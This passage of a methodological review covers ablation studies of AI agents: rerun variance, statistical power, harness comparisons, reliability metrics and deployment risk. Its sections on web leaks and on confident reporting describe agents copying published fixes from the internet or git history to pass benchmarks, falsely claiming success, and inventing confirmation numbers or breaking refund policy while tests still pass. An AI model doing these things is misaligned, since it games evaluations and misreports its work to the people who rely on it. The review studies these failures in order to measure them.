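| Model | ReAct alone | With Self-Refine | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $30.39 | $32.74 | $40.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $31.53 | $15.87 | $32.93 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, thinking | $26.97 | $26.44 | $33.58 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, not thinking | $9.49 | $20.21 | $27.88 |
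| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | $12.64 | $18.36 | $14.69 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, not thinking | $10.30 | −$0.09 | $14.68 |

Chen and colleagues call reflection a general-purpose correction layer, mainly because Self-Refine helped GPT-5 mini in several combinations. But their full results show the same profits for GPT-5 mini as for Qwen3.5 9B. This looks like a copying error, so the GPT-5 mini evidence needs checking. In the table above, Self-Refine helped in three cases and hurt in three.

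Reflexion raised profit in all six. If it had no effect, that would happen by chance about one time in 64. But Reflexion also gives the agent experience from earlier attempts, which Self-Refine doesn't. A fairer test would let both agents make the same earlier attempts but give one of them only the raw records, without written lessons.

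## Swapping the whole harness compared with running it again

Many ablations of coding agents run each version only once. Suppose an agent fixes 60% of bugs with some part and 57% without it. To find out how much of that gap could be luck, a researcher can run the full agent again unchanged. If the second run also scores 57%, the gap is no bigger than the difference between two runs of the same agent. This control is called a rerun, and most of the experiments described so far don't have one.

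Replacing the whole harness is the biggest change anyone can make to an agent while keeping its model. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used reruns to judge the effect of this change. Earlier comparisons had not established how much of the difference between harnesses was due to chance. For example, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found gaps of up to 8 points, but they ran each combination only once.

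### Three harnesses on the hardest bugs

The three harnesses in Liu and Han's study differ widely. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a shell and doesn't shorten long histories. Claude Code and OpenCode add file tools, long instructions and automatic summaries. The instructions and tool definitions sent with every model call take up about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

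The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified. One set contains the 45 bugs that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour, and the other contains 447 easier ones, of which 445 could be scored. Seven models attempted the hard set, without internet access. Each number below is the count of bugs fixed in one run.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
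| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent fixed five more bugs than OpenCode in the first run, a gap of 11 points. In the second run, each of the three harnesses fixed 24. Each harness has the best average on two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie for best on the remaining one.

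Liu and Han also counted flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. Rerunning the same harness flipped a median of six of the 45 hard tasks (13%). Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%.

Equal flip rates are weaker evidence of equal harnesses than they appear. Suppose a task succeeds with probability p in one harness and q in the other. Two runs in different harnesses disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same harness disagree, averaging over the two harnesses, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting gives

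extra flips from the swap = (p − q)²

A harness that raised the chance of success by 10 points on every task would therefore add only 1 point to the flip rate, whereas one that turned 10% of tasks from certain failures into certain successes would add 10 points. So the flip rates suggest that neither harness has a large group of tasks that only it can solve, but a modest improvement on every task would barely change them.

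A more direct check also found no such groups. In 12 cases with the two Qwen models, exactly one harness in a pair solved the task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in 5 cases and a different one in the other 7. The agents also edited much the same files after a swap as after a rerun.

### Putting a limit on the difference

A modest general improvement would show up in the success rate, given enough tasks. Four models also ran on the larger set, with these differences in percentage points:

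| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

A small experiment can miss a real difference, so Liu and Han checked whether the whole 90% interval for each difference lay within 5 points of zero, which would make a larger gap unlikely. It did for eight of the twelve differences. The other four all compare OpenCode with another harness on a Qwen model. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. That interval applies only to the average, so a 2-point difference on any one model remains possible.

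Even on the larger set, running each harness once can give a misleading result. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were 0.2 points apart in the first run and 3.4 in the second. The second gap was statistically significant even after correcting for the three pairs of harnesses tested. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

### What it takes to detect 2 to 5 points

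Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a real effect. In a paired test, it depends on how many tasks the two versions get different results on, which is about six on the hard set. If neither harness is better, one of them will still win all six about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With only five such tasks, one would win all five 6% of the time, which is above it. A significant result on this set therefore requires a lead of at least six tasks, or 13 points.

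Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 12.9 points about half the time. One run of each harness on the larger set would detect a 5.2-point difference 80% of the time.

Small experiments also overestimate the effects they detect. If a part really adds 4 points, a test on 45 tasks will usually miss it. When the test does find a significant gain, the estimate will be at least 13 points, more than three times the real effect.

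Many ablation effects in coding agents are between 2 and 5 points, such as the 3 points SWE-agent gained from its linter. The number of tasks needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting 2 points with one run of each version would take about 3,000 tasks, six times as many as SWE-bench Verified has.

The alternative is to repeat the runs. Bjarnason and colleagues reran each agent ten times and found that its scores differed by up to 6 points. The standard deviation between runs on the 500 tasks was typically 1.5 points. They used this to calculate how many runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a given gain.

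| True gain | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

An ablation would therefore need 9,000 attempts in total to detect a 2-point effect. These figures come from fairly weak models, and an agent with more consistent results would need fewer attempts.

One of their examples shows how such large differences arise. Qwen3-32B attempted the same bug in Django, a web framework, twice at temperature 0. The first 93 tokens of the two runs were identical. Then one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later inserted its new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Removing a tool or a paragraph of instructions changes the text before the first generated token,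 so an ablation changes where chance divergences like this one occur, in addition to removing the part.

Someone with a single recurring job can't average over 500 bugs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each combination of agent and model 52 times. When two agents were compared on three runs each, the one with the lower long-run average came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agents on the same model apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were still useful for getting a better program, because the researchers could keep the best result that followed the rules.

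### Pairings where the harness mattered

OpenCode did much worse than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. This could be because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens. In 34 OpenCode attempts, the last step was a cut-off response, and 33 of those attempts failed.

Liu and Han tested this explanation by changing one thing at a time. They raised the limit to about 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a gain that could be due to chance. Separately, they added Claude Code's prompt to continue to OpenCode and reran 41 tasks that had failed after a final cut-off or without any change to the code. Success was 63.4% with the prompt and 58.5% without it, even though the unmodified OpenCode had failed all 41 the first time. Whether a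 run reaches the limit seems to be largely luck, so the limit probably accounts for some of the deficit, but these tests don't show how much.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard set, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, its lead was under 2 points. A team that tested OpenCode with only one of these models could reach a different conclusion depending on which model it chose.

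*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) reports larger gaps. It tested six harnesses, including OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with three smaller models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst harnesses differed by 28 to 44 points, depending on the model.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 57 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 49 |
| Devstral-Small | 44 | 22 |

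Each combination ran once, so the first two gaps could easily be noise. The third, with Devstral-Small, is too large for that, because even if the two harnesses had solved entirely different tasks, chance would produce a split of 44 to 22 only about 1% of the time. Half of mini-SWE-agent's failures with this model were runs that stalled, repeated themselves or used up their budget, compared with 7% of OpenHands' failures. OpenHands' maintainers helped develop Devstral.

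### Similar scores at different prices

Cost varied more than success between harnesses, and the size of the difference also depended on the model. On the hard set, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per task than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5. With GLM-5.3-Flash it cost 3.2 times as much, and 4 times as much in the rerun. Claude Code, the most expensive harness with GLM, fixed 41 bugs out of 90 over two runs at 4.28 yuan per fix, while OpenCode fixed 36 at 1.36 yuan per fix. If Claude Code's five extra fixes weren't due to chance, each cost about 25 yuan.

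The agent with the shortest instructions isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent made 141 model calls per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and its growing history made it slightly more expensive than Claude Code. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, describes a separate Berkeley study, HarnessTax, which ran each task three times and also found that the choice of harness changed cost far more than success.

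### An average of two opposite effects

A difference near zero can also arise when gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) compared harnesses made by the models' own developers with deepagents, a harness that works with many companies' models. The 80 tasks were private or newly published, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Each agent attempted every task twice.

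With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness scored 1.25 points higher (95% interval −4.4 to 6.9). With Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points lower (interval −10.0 to 7.5). These intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good, and the Claude average combines contrasting results.

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Tasks | Anthropic's harness | deepagents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
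| Work on existing projects | 61 | 37.7% | 46.7% | −9.0 points |
| Programming contest problems | 19 | 84.2% | 60.5% | +23.7 points |
| All tasks | 80 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points |

The overall figure depends on the mix of tasks. Contest problems made up 24% of these tasks, and if they had made up about 28%, the two effects would have cancelled out. With equal numbers of each kind, Anthropic's harness would have led by about 7 points.

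To see whether chance could produce this contrast, Arjmandi shuffled the labels "project" and "contest" among the tasks many times. Only 0.3% of the shuffles gave a contrast as large. But Arjmandi chose this way of dividing the tasks after seeing the results, and with several possible divisions, one may show a large contrast by chance. The contest group is also small. A new experiment that fixed the two groups in advance would give much better evidence. The same is true when an ablation seems to help on one kind of task and hurt on another.

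### When the web tool supplies the answer

The bugs in SWE-bench come from public projects that have already fixed them and published the fixes. Liu and Han cut off internet access because agents were looking up the fixes. In their early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen agents fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%), while Claude agents did so in 4 of 445. Among the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network.

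This could badly distort an ablation of a web tool. Suppose each attempt would have a 71% chance of passing without the published fix. With internet access, the overall success rate would be about 89%, so removing access would lower it by 18 points. That drop would look like evidence that web search helps the agent solve problems, when it had only let the agent copy the answer.

Deleting the tool may not stop the copying either, since an agent with a shell can download the same page with a command. Liu and Han had to block the network. Some benchmarks also leave the solution in the project's git history, which records past and sometimes later changes to the code. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful runs and found that copying from the git history was especially common.

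How much a leak matters depends on the model. On SWE-bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks they compared for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5, but only 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. The runs had different settings, so the differences can't be attributed to the models alone. Claude agents mostly left the answers alone in Liu and Han's study, but Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Scores fell sharply when the researchers sealed the git history and restricted internet access.

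A fair ablation of web access needs a version between full access and none. In this version, the agent could still look up documentation but not the project's own pages, copies of them, or any later git history. The drop in performance from full access to this version would measure the effect of the leak, and the further drop from removing the web would measure the value of looking things up.

### Equal harnesses with unequal parts

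File tools, long instructions and summaries may still be useful even though Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent nearly tie, because the effects of a harness's parts can cancel out. If the file tools add 6 points and an overlong prompt lowers the score by 6, the complete harness does no better than a bare shell, but removing the file tools would still lose 6 points.

Context management is a likely example. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, and at least one other harness solved 3 of those. Summarizing earlier context might therefore have added up to 6.7 points to an agent that already scored about the same as OpenCode. Lewis's large gain from managing a small context window is much stronger evidence that one part of a harness can matter.

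Two harnesses with similar scores can also depend on different components. Turning off written reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its success rate by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but raised it by 2 in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode. Only the loss is larger than chance would readily explain, and it came from one of three tests on a small set of tasks.

Liu and Han ran one ablation inside a harness, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. In three unmodified runs, the agent fixed 36, 35 and 35 of the hard bugs. Without the file-editing tools, it edited through the shell and fixed 36 and 37 in two runs. Without the shell, it couldn't run any tests but still fixed 34. Its reasoning grew from about 5,000 tokens per task to 10,000, so it may have reasoned through what it would otherwise have tested. These results can't rule out a loss of a few points. They also don't show that Opus 5 could do without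 both the shell and the file-editing tools, since it would have had no way to change the code.

Some experiments that compare harnesses don't isolate the effect of the whole harness, let alone one part of it. Baltes and Treude reviewed 226 such experiments and found that 35 never changed the harness by itself. Only 15 of the experiments they examined gave the exact version of every harness. Baltes and Treude propose that researchers share one reference harness and add each feature as a separate extension, so that different teams' ablations start from the same agent.

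## What an average success rate leaves out

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed on a given task and in how much harm their failures do. Running each agent more times makes the average more precise, but the average still doesn't measure these differences. Adding a tool, memory or self-critique can therefore raise an agent's average without making it more dependable.

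### Two agents that both average 80%

Suppose two customer-service agents each complete 80% of requests. The first has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, while the second always completes the same 80% of requests and always fails the rest. The share of requests completed on all four of four attempts, called pass^4, is 0.8⁴, or 41%, for the first agent and 80% for the second.

The second agent is easier to build a service around, because staff can learn which requests it can't complete and handle those themselves. The first benefits more from retries. With a reliable check for failure and up to four attempts, it would complete 99.8% of requests, while the second would stay at 80%. But retries help only if a failed attempt does no lasting damage.

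Real agents fall between these extremes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran GPT-5 four times on each Retail task in the original τ-bench. Its average success rate was 79% and its pass^4 was 58%. With the same average, an agent equally likely to solve every task would have had a pass^4 of 39%, and one that always solved the same tasks would have had 79%, so GPT-5 was about halfway between.

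Suppose a team adds a self-critique step to the second agent. The step fixes half of the attempts that used to fail, but it occasionally causes a failure where the agent used to succeed.

| | Success on the 80% it always solved | Success on the 20% it never solved | Average success | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-critique | 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| With self-critique | 95% | 50% | 86% | 66% |

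Self-critique raised the agent's average success rate by 6 points, but the shop's staff could no longer rely on the agent for any kind of request. An ablation that reported only the average would not show this loss of reliability.

### Inconsistency without a harness

Some of this inconsistency comes from the model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models without tools or a harness on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

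The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and every variant in a question family, they averaged 86%. They scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could answer every question, but not consistently. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

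Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Because they selected for this kind of failure, the figures don't measure the error rate on everyday easy questions.

### Four dimensions of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) take four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and define twelve measurements for them. An ablation could report each dimension with and without the part being tested.

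| Dimension | How the researchers measured it | What an ablation could report |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs per task, comparing outcomes, actions and costs | pass^k and the spread of costs |
| Robustness | Success after rewording the task, changing data formats or making tools fail | Success under each change |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence compared with its results | How often it is more confident in a success than in a failure |
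| Severity of failure | Broken rules, each graded low, medium or high | The number of violations at each grade |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, whose questions require web browsing and work with files. Success rates rose much more than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the task changed.

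The results for predictability were mixed. Recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

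Some of these measures can mislead if an ablation reports them alone:

- **Consistency.** The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score of 1.
- **Robustness.** The score is success under changed conditions divided by ordinary success. Suppose a part raises ordinary success from 50% to 60%, and success with reworded tasks from 45% to 50%. The ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.83, although the agent now does better on both.
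- **Severity.** The score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, with low-grade violations weighted 0.25 and high-grade ones 1. An agent with low-grade violations in 4% of tasks gets 0.99, and so does one with high-grade violations in 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues leave severity out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide rare but serious failures.

### The few ablations that measure reliability

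Ablations rarely report pass^k. *The Devil Is in the Interface* does so in its test of file tools, which made the weakest model more consistent but barely changed average success. Most other ablations that measure more than average success have been small.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) gave a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent 20 tasks, such as booking meetings and ordering products, and tested it with and without Reflexion's written self-reflection. Gupta reworded the tasks, added distracting details, and made some tool calls fail.

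| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Success, original wording | 97.5% | 96.3% |
| Success, reworded with distractions | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Tool faults the agent recovered from | 38 of 47 | 35 of 52 |

Gupta suggests that reflection may make faults more harmful. But each success rate comes from 80 attempts, so the gaps in the first two rows are one success and three successes. Chance alone would also produce a difference in recovery this large more than one time in ten. The design is worth repeating with more tasks, because testing only the original wording would have shown almost no difference.

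*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which ten open-weight models attempted 396 tasks three times each, with and without a simple memory of earlier events. On long tasks, memory lowered the score or left it unchanged for all ten models. However, the score is average partial credit, so it doesn't show whether memory made the agents more or less consistent.

In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents experiment with the pins of a hidden circuit and then design an efficient replacement. When the prompt also described the circuit's function, GPT-6 Astra passed 7 of the 18 tasks in both runs, up from 5. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 6, but the average gap between its two scores on the same task shrank from 16.0 points to 7.1. This experiment added information to the prompt rather than a component to the harness, but it shows that a change can make an agent's scores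 more consistent without raising the number of tasks it passes every time. Two weaker models had small gaps because they scored near zero in both runs.

Some differences between runs may not affect success. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details of the calls. Only consistency in the choice and order of tools predicted success, so an ablation that counted every difference between runs would mostly record harmless variation.

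### Chains of coding requests

A developer who keeps using an agent on the same project needs it to avoid breaking what already works. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether agents do this with 280 chains of 20 coding requests, taken from the histories of real Python projects. Each request starts a fresh conversation on the code left by the previous one, and the agent never learns whether its work passed the hidden tests. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the hidden tests. The regression rate is the share of chains in which the agent broke a test that had been passing, even if it repaired the damage later.

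With mini-SWE-agent as the harness, ten models completed an average of 51% of chains, although they completed about 95% of individual requests. If mistakes were independent, an agent with a 95% success rate per request would complete 20 requests without a mistake 36% of the time. The agents made no mistakes in about 40% of chains, and in about another 11% they made mistakes but repaired them by the end.

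Cuadron and Gupta then ran four of the models on 58 chains in three other harnesses: OpenAI's Codex CLI, the OpenHands SDK and pi. All three give the model more tools than mini-SWE-agent's single shell, but no model completed more chains in any of them than in mini-SWE-agent. The results ranged from no change to a drop of 29 points, and in five of the twelve comparisons the drop was larger than chance would readily explain.

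GLM-5.3-Flash's regression rate, the share of chains in which it broke working code, was 26% with mini-SWE-agent and 36% to 62% with the other harnesses. Each combination ran only once, and the harnesses differed in more than their tools, so the extra tools may not be the cause. The choice of measure can also affect a comparison between harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 completed more chains with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands (39 versus 34), but slightly fewer without any mistake along the way (29 versus 30).

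A second experiment added an external verifier. When a request failed the hidden tests, the harness notified the agent that verification had failed and allowed one round of repairs. For all ten models, this raised the number of completed chains by 1 to 22 points and the regression rate by 3 to 9 points. The researchers attribute the regressions to the repair round starting in a fresh conversation, where the agent has to work out what the code does before it can fix it.

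That verifier never rejected correct work. On 100 chains, the researchers also tried verifiers that sometimes did. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5:

| Verifier | Chains completed | Chains with a regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 20 |
| Never wrong | 76 | 28 |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 71 | 41 |
| Rejects 50% of correct work | 67 | 44 |

With the verifier in the third row, the agent completed slightly more chains than without one, but it broke working code in twice as many. The increase in chains with broken code was smaller for the four other models with finished results, at 5 to 12 points. A language model would probably be a worse verifier than this one. When the researchers had models review finished code, the stricter models rejected 41% to 58% of correct work, and the lenient ones accepted 77% to 95% of wrong work.

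Agents are even less consistent on larger requests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each with 5 to 15 steps and a time budget of two to four hours per step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, succeeded in 18.5% of attempts and solved 31.9% of tasks at least once in four tries. It therefore failed in about 42% of its attempts at those tasks. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success.

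### Mistakes behind a confident report or a passing score

A failure does more harm if nobody notices it. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have finished a task that the oracle marks as failed. It becomes a false pass if the system accepts the agent's claim. In 1,730 failed runs from τ²-bench, false successes made up about 45% of failures in Airline, 47% in Retail and 3% in Telecom. The rate may be lower in Telecom because the simulated customer can check the phone independently, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

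The share of failures that agents wrongly reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. If two agents with these rates each completed 80% of requests, one would wrongly report success on 2.6% of all requests and the other on 15.8%, but their average success rates would be the same.

Advani found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies detected false success better than language models did. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best model judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it is more useful for choosing which runs a person should check than for rejecting runs automatically.

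A run can also pass the oracle after the agent has broken the rules. It may have invented a confirmation number, misstated the refund policy or made a change the policy forbids. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success". They had GPT-5 check each τ-bench run for six kinds of problem, including breaches of policy, made-up facts and ignored customer preferences. These are the Retail results, first with the ordinary score and then counting only successes without any of these problems:

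| Model | Success | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Mistral has a higher ordinary score than Kimi, but not after the violations are excluded. An ablation that removed a policy check could be misleading in the same way, because the success rate might even rise if the check had been blocking improper shortcuts.

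The researchers read all 131 Airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with about 94% of its verdicts. They didn't report a similar review of the successes it had passed, so the judge may have missed some violations. The score also counts every violation equally, whether the agent misstated a minor rule or issued an unauthorised refund.

### From a benchmark to a deployment

Even a benchmark that measured all of this couldn't supply the failure rate of a particular deployment. The mix of tasks is one reason. If w_c is the share of requests of type c, and s_c is the agent's success on that type, then

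overall success = sum of (w_c × s_c)

Suppose a planning step raises the success rate by 10 points on complex requests and lowers it by 5 on simple ones. It would raise the average by 2.5 points on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but lower it by 3.5 points in a shop where 90% of requests are simple.

A shop could correct for this by reweighting the benchmark results, but only if the agent did equally well on each type of request in the benchmark and in the shop. Real customers word their requests differently from simulated ones, and many models are sensitive to wording. Companies also change their databases and tools after testing. The benchmark may also contain errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. With the faulty tasks included, agents looked less successful and more overconfident,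 since the oracle sometimes marked correct results wrong.

Rare, serious failures are the hardest to estimate. Running 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. If none contains a serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, using a 95% limit and treating the runs as independent. For a shop with 10,000 requests a month, that rate would mean about 230 serious failures a month. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs on requests like the shop's own, with no serious failures.

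The consequences also depend on whether someone reviews the result before it takes effect, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable working alone.

A shop can estimate its own failure rate by checking a random sample of finished requests, including those the agent reported as successful. If the true rate is 5%, a sample of 300 would usually give an estimate within about 2.5 points. The shop could test a part of the harness by switching it on for a random half of its requests and checking a sample from each half, with a person approving any action that can't be undone.
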